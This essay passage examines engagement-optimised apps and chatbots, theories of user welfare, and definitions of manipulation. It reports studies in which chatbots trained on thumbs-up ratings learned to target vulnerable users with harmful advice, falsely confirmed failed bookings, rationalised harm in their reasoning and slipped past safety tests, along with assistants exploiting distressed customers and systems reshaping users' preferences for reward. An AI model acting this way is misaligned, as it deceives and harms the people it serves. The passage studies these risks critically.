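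No sensible developer would knowingly accept that exchange rate, but few developers define their rewards in minutes of sleep. If the app can't measure sleep, the reward gives it no weight, and the warning scores highest however little an open is worth. The threshold also depends on the alternatives. If nobody has written a wind-down reminder, the warning only has to score higher than sending nothing, which it does once an open counts for more than about 13 minutes of sleep.

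The problem is worse because developers can often measure engagement sooner than benefit. Suppose nobody would have opened the app unprompted and people's sleep time has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. By the usual standards for planning a trial, the developer would need about 46 people per message to detect the difference in opens and about 565 to detect the difference in sleep. A small company could know by the next morning which message gets more opens, but might never collect enough data to learn which one helps.

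Measuring sleep can still miss harm, because the average can rise while some users sleep less. Another message might add 2 minutes of sleep a night for 98% of users and reduce it by an hour for the other 2%, perhaps because it makes people with insomnia worry about not sleeping. The average change is 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 60, a gain of 0.76 minutes. An A/B test with enough users would show an improvement, even though 20,000 of every million users would lose an hour a night.

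Personalisation could make this better or worse. If the software is rewarded for improving sleep and can recognise the vulnerable 2%, it will learn not to message them, and the average gain will rise to 1.96 minutes. But if it is rewarded for opens, it will learn to message worried people lying awake the most, provided they are the most likely to reach for their phones.

### Singling out the susceptible

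*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration that a language model can learn this sort of targeting. The reward was user approval, given as a thumbs up or down, rather than time spent. But a thumbs up, like an open, takes little effort, and users can give it for bad reasons.

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation. In the first, users talked about personal problems as if with a therapist. In the second, they asked for help with a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, they were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and in the fourth, they asked about politics. Language models played the users and rated the replies.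 After each round, the researchers adjusted the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and they continued until the ratings stopped improving.

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging therapy users to take drugs or turn to violence if that was what they wanted to hear. It told customers that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It told wavering users less about the risks, and told users with extreme political opinions that they were right.

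Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. The background text described a minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users gave high ratings for encouragement to do harmful things. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest ratings from both, so the chatbot learned to do it even when the text didn't call the minority gullible. At 2%, a random sample of 50 conversations would include one susceptible user on average.

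The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly fell. The chatbot's scores on standard safety tests did improve, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead, which is harder to spot.

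Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the problem too. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. When asked to write out their reasoning before replying, chatbots trained this way nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so a developer could not have relied on their stated motives to catch the problem.

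The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. A language model may give a distorted picture of what a gullible person would reward, and Williams and colleagues themselves call the set-up for the wavering users unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as some small minority rates replies this way. That seems reasonable, but the experiment can't show how large the minority is or how consistently its members would reward harm. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and the models are old. Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters compared with Llama's 8 billion, went wrong in similar ways.

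### Evidence from real products

Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract hearts from users, while keeping helpfulness and safety as part of the reward. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The proportion of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye repeatedly for no reason.

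The explanation is that people often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one. The new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on a popular sign of satisfaction therefore made the chatbot worse at keeping people talking. The problems that result from training on a signal depend on what accompanies it, and a developer may not foresee them.

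A defender of such signals can point to the version that gave hearts a third as much weight. It gained 9.7% more hearts, lost 4% in helpfulness and showed no repetitive goodbyes, so careful weighting does seem to limit the damage. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several behaviours over several periods, so a developer can notice if one improves at the expense of others.

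Meta has also trained chatbots more directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each of the eight versions released after the public launch against the previous version for a week. Seven increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in the number of days people used the characters and up to 19.4% in how much users interacted with them.

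Version 12, the exception, shows how a proxy can fail when a model is optimised for it. Engagement takes too long to measure for training on individual replies, so Nie and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies people would find engaging. In conversations from ordinary users, this model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high share. But the amount of actual use fell by 2.9%, and the number of days on which people used it hardly changed. Version 12 also used noticeably more emojis. The team now treats a share above 65% in these comparisons as a warning sign.

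They caught the mistake because they could compare predicted engagement with actual engagement a week later. They had no similar way to notice if engagement stopped tracking benefit. They monitored safety, needless refusals, tone and obedience to instructions, but none of these shows whether people who talked to the characters more were better off for it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conflicts between what users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, approved of and what benefited them. They used software to sort 1.5 million conversations by whether the chatbot might be distorting people's beliefs, making their moral judgments for them or taking over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate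 or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs up more often than average.

Some people clearly regretted sending partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written, and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on a false belief showed no regret, so even asking them later might not have revealed the harm. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, mostly measured the potential for harm, since one conversation rarely shows what happened next. They acknowledge that some people may really want to defer to a chatbot. Still, the ratings came from actual users, which makes the central assumption of Williams and colleagues more believable.

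Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, show that newer models can exploit a customer's weakness without special training. They gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and added a hidden instruction to steer the customer towards an option the model would not normally recommend. Fourteen did so, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money as an argument. One assistant told an airline customer that, with money so tight, she should take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

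For the nine open models in the test, the instruction raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said money was tight than when they said it was no issue. The gap between anxious and calm customers was 6.7 points. But customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less exposed than those who said they knew a lot.

These customers were fictional, and the pressure came from an instruction rather than a reward. Han and colleagues had real users and a real reward, but they broke down their results by topic rather than by how vulnerable the users were. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It is therefore still uncertain whether a commercial product has learned from engagement alone to single out vulnerable people, though there is now some evidence for each of the necessary steps.

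### Does more use go with feeling better?

Ash, the mental-health chatbot whose prompts Zhu and colleagues selected for next-day retention, is a good case for testing the opposite result. If people who return more often also do better, retention may be a reasonable target. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. At the start and end, users answered one question each about life satisfaction, relationship satisfaction, sleep quality, and how many days they had left home in the past week.

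All four answers improved a little. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. People left home on 5.10 days a week instead of 4.83, which does not support the fear that the chatbot was keeping them indoors. Another question was meant to detect whether flattery had inflated people's view of themselves, and they were no more likely to say that they had special abilities.

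Users who were active on more days, had more sessions or spent more minutes in the app had slightly better scores at week four, after adjusting for their starting scores. The relationship was weak. The number of active days explained about 1% of the variation in life satisfaction not explained by starting scores, and ten more active days were associated with a score about 0.27 points higher. The number of messages users sent did not reliably predict any of the four scores.

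Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that encouraging people to return regularly may help more than encouraging long conversations, but their figures support this only loosely. Total minutes predicted life satisfaction nearly as well as active days did. The link between messages and life satisfaction was also positive and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061).

A bigger problem is the design, which had no control group. People tend to try a mental-health app when they are feeling unusually bad, so many would have improved anyway. The analysis included only people who answered the in-app questions at week four, which left out those who had given up on the app. Those who remained were heavier users than is typical of Ash, active on a median of 19 days out of 28. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The lead author received a stipend from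 the company, and the fourth lists it among several sources of pay or funding.

Even a strong correlation between active days and better scores would not have shown that retention is safe to maximise. Some people presumably came back because Ash was helping them. A new prompt that brought more people back by, say, ending each conversation on a cliffhanger would add active days without making Ash more helpful. To test whether increasing retention benefits users, researchers would have to randomly vary how strongly the chatbot draws people back and then ask them how they are doing. Slingshot AI already compares prompts in randomised tests and offers users a short health questionnaire every two weeks, but the tests would have to run for several weeks instead of 48 hours.

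## What counts as a person's long-term interest

Researchers have to decide what counts as a benefit before they can find out whether an app benefits its users. The trials described so far measured steps, sleep, pill-taking or satisfaction with life, and each measure rests on an assumption about what is good for people. Philosophers and economists disagree about the right standard, which matters most when what a user wants now conflicts with her health or with what she wanted earlier.

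Three invented users show where the standards differ. A smoker has told a stop-smoking app that she wants to quit, but tonight she craves a cigarette and silences the app until morning. A woman with an eating disorder sincerely wants her calorie-tracking app to lower her daily limit and warn her sooner. A man has grown attached to a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or source of emotional support. He talks to it every evening and calls it the best thing in his life, although two years ago the idea would have depressed him.

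### What people choose

The simplest standard is what a person actually does. Economists call the preferences someone's choices show her revealed preferences, and they have traditionally measured welfare by how well these are satisfied. By this standard, the stop-smoking app should go quiet, the calorie app should tighten the limit and the companion app should keep talking.

The best argument for this standard is that outsiders know less than the user does. The smoker knows how bad the craving is, and the man knows what his evenings were like before, while the companies have a log of taps and messages. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) connect deference to people's own judgments with the liberal political tradition and with the idea that each person is uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made her better off. Even Hausman, who defends nudges, concedes that policymakers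 can't tell whether a particular employee should be saving for retirement, since the employee may need the money for something more important.

Another argument is that anyone allowed to overrule people for the sake of what they "really" want has an excuse to control them, and those people will find it hard to object if their objections are treated as further signs of confusion. A company would have a motive to conclude that using its product was in its users' true interests. People also make mistakes when they choose for themselves, but they can notice and correct them, whereas a company's mistake about people's interests would affect all its users at once.

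But people's choices depend on how and when they are asked. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had first been given the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same.

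An app controls how and when it asks users for a decision, which can affect their answer. Suppose a smoker installs an app to help her quit, then agrees at 11 p.m. to silence its messages. If she would have refused at 8 a.m., her agreement partly reflects the hour. A system that learns when users are most likely to agree can create the preference that its owner then claims to respect. Revealed preference infers what people want from what they choose. We can't use it alone to decide whether installing the app or silencing it should count for more. It also gives critics of engagement metrics little basis for objecting, because users chose to open the app and send each message.

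### What people would choose with a clear head

Thaler and Sunstein's standard of fully informed, rational and self-controlled choice is meant to correct for this. Economists estimate what people would choose under this standard by removing the effects of mistakes from their actual choices, which Hausman has called preference purification. Sometimes the mistake is obvious. Infante and colleagues accept that a household has probably made one if it pays more than it needs to for the same electricity. The smoker's case is also fairly easy, because with complete self-control she would do what she told the app she wanted.

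In other cases, somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) discusses a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. She prefers £140 because she cares much less about her retired self than about her present one. If that is an error of reasoning, correcting it would lead her to pay £200, but if it is one of her values, she would go on paying £140. Economists and philosophers have argued for both views.

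The woman with the eating disorder is a more serious case of the same difficulty. She may know more about nutrition than most people, and have thought about little else for months. Whether her purified self would want the stricter limit depends on whether we treat her fear of gaining weight as a distortion or as part of what she values. A doctor would call it a symptom, and would surely be right, but that judgment comes from medical knowledge of what the illness does to people, not from her own preferences.

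Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of an influence once they have been informed about it and had time to think. It concerns the nudge as well as its result. Pettigrew points out that being glad of a choice is different from being glad that somebody nudged you into it, since some people would rather make their own mistakes. Whether the man with the companion app would endorse its influence depends largely on what we tell him and what we ask. If he learned that the company tests the app's replies for retention, he might not mind, or he might feel that someone had made a fool of him.

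### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein say nudging aims to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that welfare is the goal, and that people's own judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. He accepts the charge of paternalism and intends the test to limit what a paternalist may do. He thinks a good nudge works like a satellite navigation system, which overrides the driver's ideas about the route but not about the destination.

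Many nudges clearly pass Sunstein's test, which is whether people are better off by their own judgement. A forgetful heart patient who wants to take his pills is glad of his doctor's text messages. A smoker who wishes he had never started quits because the pictures on cigarette packets disturb him, and he is glad too. Both men wanted the result before they were nudged. The test is inconclusive for a woman who is content with a cheap, limited health plan because it was the default, but would have been just as content with an expensive one if that had been the default. Sunstein concludes that whoever sets the default must then ask directly which plan is better for her, or find out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves.

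The economist Robert Sugden accepts the test for people with self-control problems but doubts that many would admit to having one. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had at least some issue with self-control. He began the question by telling them that many people believe they have one, which may have encouraged them to agree. People can also admit to the problem without wanting software to deal with it, though those who download a stop-smoking app usually admit to the problem and want the help.

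The smoker's reminders therefore pass, assuming she is glad of them in the morning. Unfortunately, the stricter calorie alerts may also pass, because the woman asked for them in advance and may be grateful afterwards that they helped her eat less. Sunstein could reply that her judgment is only evidence about her welfare, and poor evidence in this case. That seems correct, but the app then needs another measure of what is good for her.

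### Is there a rational self to consult?

Infante and colleagues think the person who would hold purified preferences doesn't exist. Explaining inconsistent choices as distortions implies that each of us has a rational self with consistent preferences, trapped inside what they call a psychological shell. They find no support for this in psychology. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. But the slow kind evolved later and seems mainly to assist the fast kind when it runs into difficulty, so we shouldn't assume it can produce a full set of preferences on its own.

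They illustrate this with an imaginary cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, what SuperReasoner picks is what Joe really wants. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may have no formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, just as Joe does. If we insist that a rational person must rank the two, SuperReasoner might have to invent a ranking, which would tell us very little about Joe.

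The objection is less serious in the smoker's case. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two competing systems, much like the impulsive and reflective selves described earlier, may suit drug users who keep trying and failing to quit. It is more serious for the man with the companion app, who has to weigh an easy, reliable comfort against the effort and risk of human company. There may be no fact about how his rational self would weigh them.

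Sunstein replies that people often do have clear preferences beforehand, as the heart patient does. Even when they don't, the test rules out some nudges. If a redesigned cafeteria leads a customer to choose salad, the redesign fails the test unless she at least likes the salad.

A defender could also give up the idea of an inner self and ask what small change would make a person's aims, beliefs and choices consistent. The smoker could become consistent by skipping tonight's cigarette, which is a smaller change than abandoning her plan to quit. But the woman with the eating disorder may want both to recover and to lose weight, and she could become consistent by dropping either aim. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds a similar choice behind the whole dispute. Economists can infer a person's interests either by assuming that those interests don't vary with context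 or by treating the consumer as sovereign, and the main approaches differ in which they do.

Hausman used to deny that nudging depends on an inner rational agent. He now thinks Infante and colleagues were right about Thaler and Sunstein, and he defends nudges on different grounds.

### Goods that don't depend on what people want

Hausman tells of a friend, Mary, a borderline diabetic who ate two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regretted it the next morning. He calls this a mistake because the mousse was likely to harm her. Her regret doesn't prove that the Mary who refuses dessert is the real one, since she may be a "repressed epicure" who has never shaken off a strict upbringing. Hausman thinks that to justify putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria, we need only know that fruit is healthier than mousse, that health is good for people, and that mousse has no comparable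 advantage.

This resembles what philosophers call objective accounts of well-being, but it claims less. Those accounts hold that things such as health and close relationships are good for people whatever they prefer. Hausman offers no such theory and admits that his rules of thumb avoid the hard questions. But an objective account gives the most direct explanation of why the calorie alerts are wrong. Malnutrition harms the woman however sincerely she wants to eat less. One can object to such accounts by asking who decides which things count as good, and whether something can really be good for a person who still doesn't care about it after long reflection.

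Rules of thumb also fail in particular cases. "Eating less is healthier" may be true of most overweight adults, but it is dangerous advice for this user. Hausman allows for different rules for different groups, but to apply the right rule here, one for people with eating disorders, the app would need to know that she has one. Nor can we tell from the rule that friendship is good for people whether the chatbot has replaced the man's friends or filled evenings he would otherwise have spent alone.

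Hausman thinks generalisations about what is good for people are too uncertain to justify coercion but good enough to justify nudges, because nudges are weak and people can easily choose otherwise. This argument is more reasonable for a bowl of fruit placed within easy reach than for a nudge an AI system has learned, which may be harder to resist.

### Who decides what health means?

Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that the software can't determine for itself what counts as health. It may learn how best to influence each user, but its developers have already set the goal in terms of things a device can track, such as weight, calories, heart rate and steps.

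Such software also can't detect whether a user values health for its own sake or as a means to something else. Kühler compares two ways of interfering with a friend who plans to take the bus to a concert. Ordering her a taxi because the bus will be late overrides only her choice of means, while keeping her at home because you think concerts are a waste of time overrides her end. An app with a fixed goal can slip from the first kind of interference into the second. For example, someone who walks to spend time with a slow elderly neighbour may get repeated suggestions to speed up.

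The goal itself is the problem for the woman with the eating disorder, because an app that defines success as eating fewer calories will record her illness as progress. Kühler warns that a single definition of health may not suit every group of users. He wants public debate about the definition and about how much health should matter compared with other things in life. Many apps let users choose their own goals from a menu, which is less presumptuous, but her illness would determine which goal she chose.

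A broader definition of long-term interest might help. *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being* (Burr, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) mentions a project on "smart living" that counts physical health, a safe home and social cohesion towards quality of life. An app with this goal might detect that a user had stopped seeing her friends. But it would also need to monitor much more of her life, and the app's owner would have an excuse to steer more of it.

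### When the influence changes the preference

In the cases so far, each person's preferences have stayed roughly the same. The case of the man with the companion app is harder to assess because his approval of the app now rests on preferences it helped to form. Economists call such preferences endogenous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines a transformative experience as one that teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes their core preferences or goals. One of its examples is falling in love for the first time. Paul and Sunstein argue that the "as judged by themselves" test gives no single answer in such cases, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. They think measures of welfare may settle the matter, although there are serious doubts about whether the two resulting lives can be compared.

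A change of preference is not suspicious in itself. Sunstein imagines a driver who enjoys phoning his friends on the way to work. He stops after seeing some vivid warnings, and soon he can't imagine why anyone would do it. His earlier self might have resented the warnings, but they plainly did him good. Sunstein also recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero has come to love Big Brother. Both men approve of what happened to them, so their approval can't distinguish the two cases.

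*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem mathematically. Developers usually train an AI system as though each user had one fixed reward function, a rule that scores everything the system might do. In the paper's model, the rule depends on the user's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first scores each exposure at −100, but a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each one at +100.

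Suppose the system shows Bob three items. The total is −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final preferences. Scoring each exposure by his preferences at that moment gives −100 + 100 + 100, or +100. The facts are the same in each case, and we can't determine from the mathematics which total to use. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period in effect use the moment-by-moment total, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. Such a system would learn to convert Bob because that total is positive.

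A more general result has been proved for a simplified case in which the user has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first. A system that plans far enough ahead will change the user's preferences if doing so raises the average long-run reward above anything achievable without the change. A system that optimises only for the next click avoids slow changes of this kind, but it will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

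### Earlier, later or timeless preferences

Judging by earlier preferences would protect Bob and count against the companion app, but it can also trap people in those preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the start and never updates. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The calorie app would do the same if it kept following the woman's first request. It is also unclear how far back to look, since the smoker wanted to quit last month but presumably wanted to smoke when she was sixteen.

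Following someone's earlier wishes can make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Judging people's interests by their later preferences respects what they learn from experience, but it also rewards an AI system for changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may earn more reward by easing her worries about her health until she is genuinely satisfied eating fast food without guilt. The usual way of training chatbots carries a similar risk, because people rate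 a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Pettigrew shows that the obvious compromise, requiring approval both before and after, can fail too. He imagines someone who rates a life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If she adopts a child, she will rate parenthood at only 12 and the child-free life at 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting leaves her with a life she values far less. A companion app could affect a lonely user in a similar way. He might want the app beforehand and still prefer it to an evening alone a year later, while enjoying both much less than he used to.

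Pettigrew's own solution is a timeless standard, a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves would think of each possible life. Take someone who now rates a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but who would rate parenthood at 128 once she was a parent. If her present self gets three times the weight of her future self, the scores are:

parenthood = ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

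child-free life = ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 12 = 12

Pettigrew would therefore allow a nudge towards adoption. The future parent values parenthood so highly that, with these numbers, it has the higher overall value whenever her future self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight.

That is a problem if the system doing the nudging can create the user's enthusiasm. Suppose that two years ago the man would have rated evenings with the companion app at 2 and evenings without it at 10, and that he would still rate a life without it at 10 if he had never started. If he now rates evenings with the app at 30, the same weights give it a score of 9, which is below 10, so the app fails. If the company makes him more attached and he rates them at 40, the score rises to 11.5 and the app passes.

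Pettigrew partly answers this by letting people give less weight to a future self in whom they don't recognise themselves, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. Two years ago, the man might have given his present self very little weight. But Pettigrew accepts that these weights are hard for anyone else to discover, and that many people have never settled on any.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule. A system may influence someone only if, under every set of preferences she could come to have, she would rate the outcome at least as highly as what would have happened had the system done nothing. The companion app would then have to stop inviting the man back, because his earlier self would object. The calorie app couldn't tighten the limit if the woman might one day recover and be horrified by it. But if tonight's craving counts as one of the smoker's possible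 sets of preferences, the stop-smoking app couldn't send its reminder either, because she would rather hear nothing while the craving lasts.

They acknowledge that their rule may permit only inaction. They compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either encourages harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even with no theory of how to do it.

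When friends do this, they normally ask how the change came about rather than going by dates or averages. If the man tried the app, compared evenings on it with his other evenings and slowly found that he preferred it, his present view deserves respect even though his earlier self would have been appalled. His view deserves less respect if the app detected that he was lonely and made him feel guilty whenever he tried to leave.

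## What makes a nudge manipulative

Most people would say that an app is manipulating a lonely man if it makes him feel guilty so that he keeps talking. They would usually mean both that the influence works in a certain way and that it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as separate questions. If "manipulation" simply meant wrongful influence, people would have to show that a reminder was wrong before they could call it manipulative, so they could not object to it on the grounds that it was manipulative. Most philosophers therefore try to define manipulation before they ask when and why it is wrong.

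Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and coercion, which leaves people only one acceptable option. But plenty of harmless influence also falls between those two. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to impress, although her suit is poor evidence of what she is like on an ordinary day, and few people would call her manipulative.

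Four cases help show how the main accounts differ. A phone prompts a woman to walk at lunchtime because she asked it to. A surgeon who thinks a patient should have an operation tells him that 90% of people survive it, rather than that 10% die, because she knows more patients agree when they hear it that way. The drinking app warns its user at 11 p.m. that her 12-day streak ends at midnight, because its software has learned that such warnings get people to open the app. A chatbot tells a user who is saying goodnight that it will be hurt if he leaves, although we can assume it has no feelings.

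### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if it undermines the assumptions that would normally let her notice it. It can be open even if she doesn't know the psychology behind it. Smokers, for example, can guess that health officials put disturbing pictures on cigarette packets to discourage smoking. But if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to drive smokers towards drink, the real purpose would be hidden, and smokers could rightly feel manipulated.

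Susser and colleagues support their definition with two cases about a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, his friends parade martinis in front of him until he gives in. In the second, his friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He stays sober, unaware of their plan, and thinks the decision was entirely his own. Susser and colleagues count only the second case as manipulation, even though it leads to the better decision, because in the first he knew what his friends were doing and could take it into account.

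The main objection is that people can manipulate each other openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, discusses Janice, whose father doesn't want her to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk also describes an employee who keeps offering drinks to a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse and lose a promotion.

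Susser and colleagues reply that people in such cases either can't resist, and so are coerced, or can resist but don't, and so are persuaded by bad reasons. This is consistent but hard to accept, because "coercion" seems too strong a word for what Janice's father did, and "persuasion" makes it sound fairer than it was.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride stops being a manipulator as soon as the customer sees through him, although he has done the same thing. A company could then claim to have solved the problem by teaching its users to spot its tricks. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, because they distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person would expect to succeed. The salesman's trick is still a manipulative practice when it fails. The distinction doesn't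 help with the case of Janice, whose father never hid anything.

The closest guide to the streak warning is Susser and colleagues' discussion of Uber. When drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them "you're $10 away from making $330!" Susser and colleagues judge this not manipulative, because drivers could see what the message was for and Uber sent much the same one to everybody. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages for when a driver's bills were due. By the same reasoning, a streak warning that goes to every user at 11 p.m. is not manipulative, but one sent when the software detects that a particular user is drunk or lonely probably is. The user can read a learned nudge, but she usually can't see why she got it and someone else didn't.

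### Reasons, tricks and mistakes

Other philosophers look at what manipulation does to a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moti Gorin, who describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". In Massimo Renzo's more exact version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond properly to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

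Renzo's account explains why the victims of manipulation often think hard about what to do. In Shakespeare's play, Iago gives Othello false suspicions and relies on him to draw conclusions from them. But it is not clear which reasons count. The drinking app's user has a reason to protect her streak if it helps her keep her resolution, and a reason to ignore it if she needs sleep. To decide whether the warning interferes with her reasoning, we would have to know how much weight she should give each reason, which brings back the disputes about long-term interest.

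Gorin also devised a counterexample. A politician uses sound arguments to win voters over, but only because her advisers tell her that they work best this year. She would switch to lies if they worked better. The voters have responded well to good reasons, so Renzo's definition seems to imply that she didn't manipulate them, yet many people would feel that she did.

Trickery accounts compare manipulation to lying. A liar gives someone a false belief, and a manipulator may also give her an unsuitable emotion or fix her attention on something unimportant. Robert Noggle proposed such a definition in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), where one of his examples is an advertiser who leads viewers to think a car will bring them youth and sex appeal. The chatbot's plea is a clear case because it creates a false belief and undeserved guilt.

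Under Noggle's 1996 definition, influence is manipulative if the influencer thinks the belief or emotion they are trying to induce is faulty. This has an odd result in the example of Janice, whose father isn't manipulating her because he sincerely believes she ought to feel guilty. Werner (2024) objects that an account centred on the influencer must also consider whether the influencer's view of how the other person should think and feel is valid. The definition is even harder to apply to AI systems, since a bandit algorithm has no beliefs about which emotions are appropriate.

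Nagging is also a problem for accounts that define manipulation as trickery. A teenager who asks his parents for a new phone forty times doesn't deceive them. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle therefore broadened his definition, so that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice (one against the person's own better judgment). Parents who buy the phone while still thinking it's a bad idea have made the second kind of mistake, even though nobody tricked them.

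This account is convincing for one version of the streak warning. Suppose the user knows that the streak is trivial and that she would be better off asleep, but opens the app anyway. The warning has led her to do something she thinks is a mistake, even though she saw through it. The account is less convincing when giving in is sensible. The parents may reasonably decide that a month of peace is worth the price of a phone. They then haven't acted against their better judgment, even though the teenager has nagged them just as much.

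### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation in their 1986 history of informed consent. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is intimidated and takes it, without being convinced that it is the best course. Refusing would have been awkward but possible, so the doctor hasn't coerced him. Faden and her co-authors count such cases, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

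On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusing worse for someone, but not so much worse that nobody could be expected to refuse. This covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which are hard to explain as hidden influence or trickery. It doesn't cover a surgeon's choice of wording, which puts no pressure on anyone. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this limit and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

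Pressure can also be innocent. A friend who truthfully says she will be hurt if you miss her wedding makes it harder for you to stay away, but she also tells you something you ought to consider. The chatbot uses almost the same words to apply the same pressure, but it has no hurt feelings.

The streak warning applies milder pressure, and the only consequence of ignoring it is one the company created, a counter that returns to zero at midnight. The strength of the pressure varies from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in financial, social or emotional desperation may be especially vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, so a plea that most users laugh at could keep a lonely user up for hours.

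### Indifference to reasons

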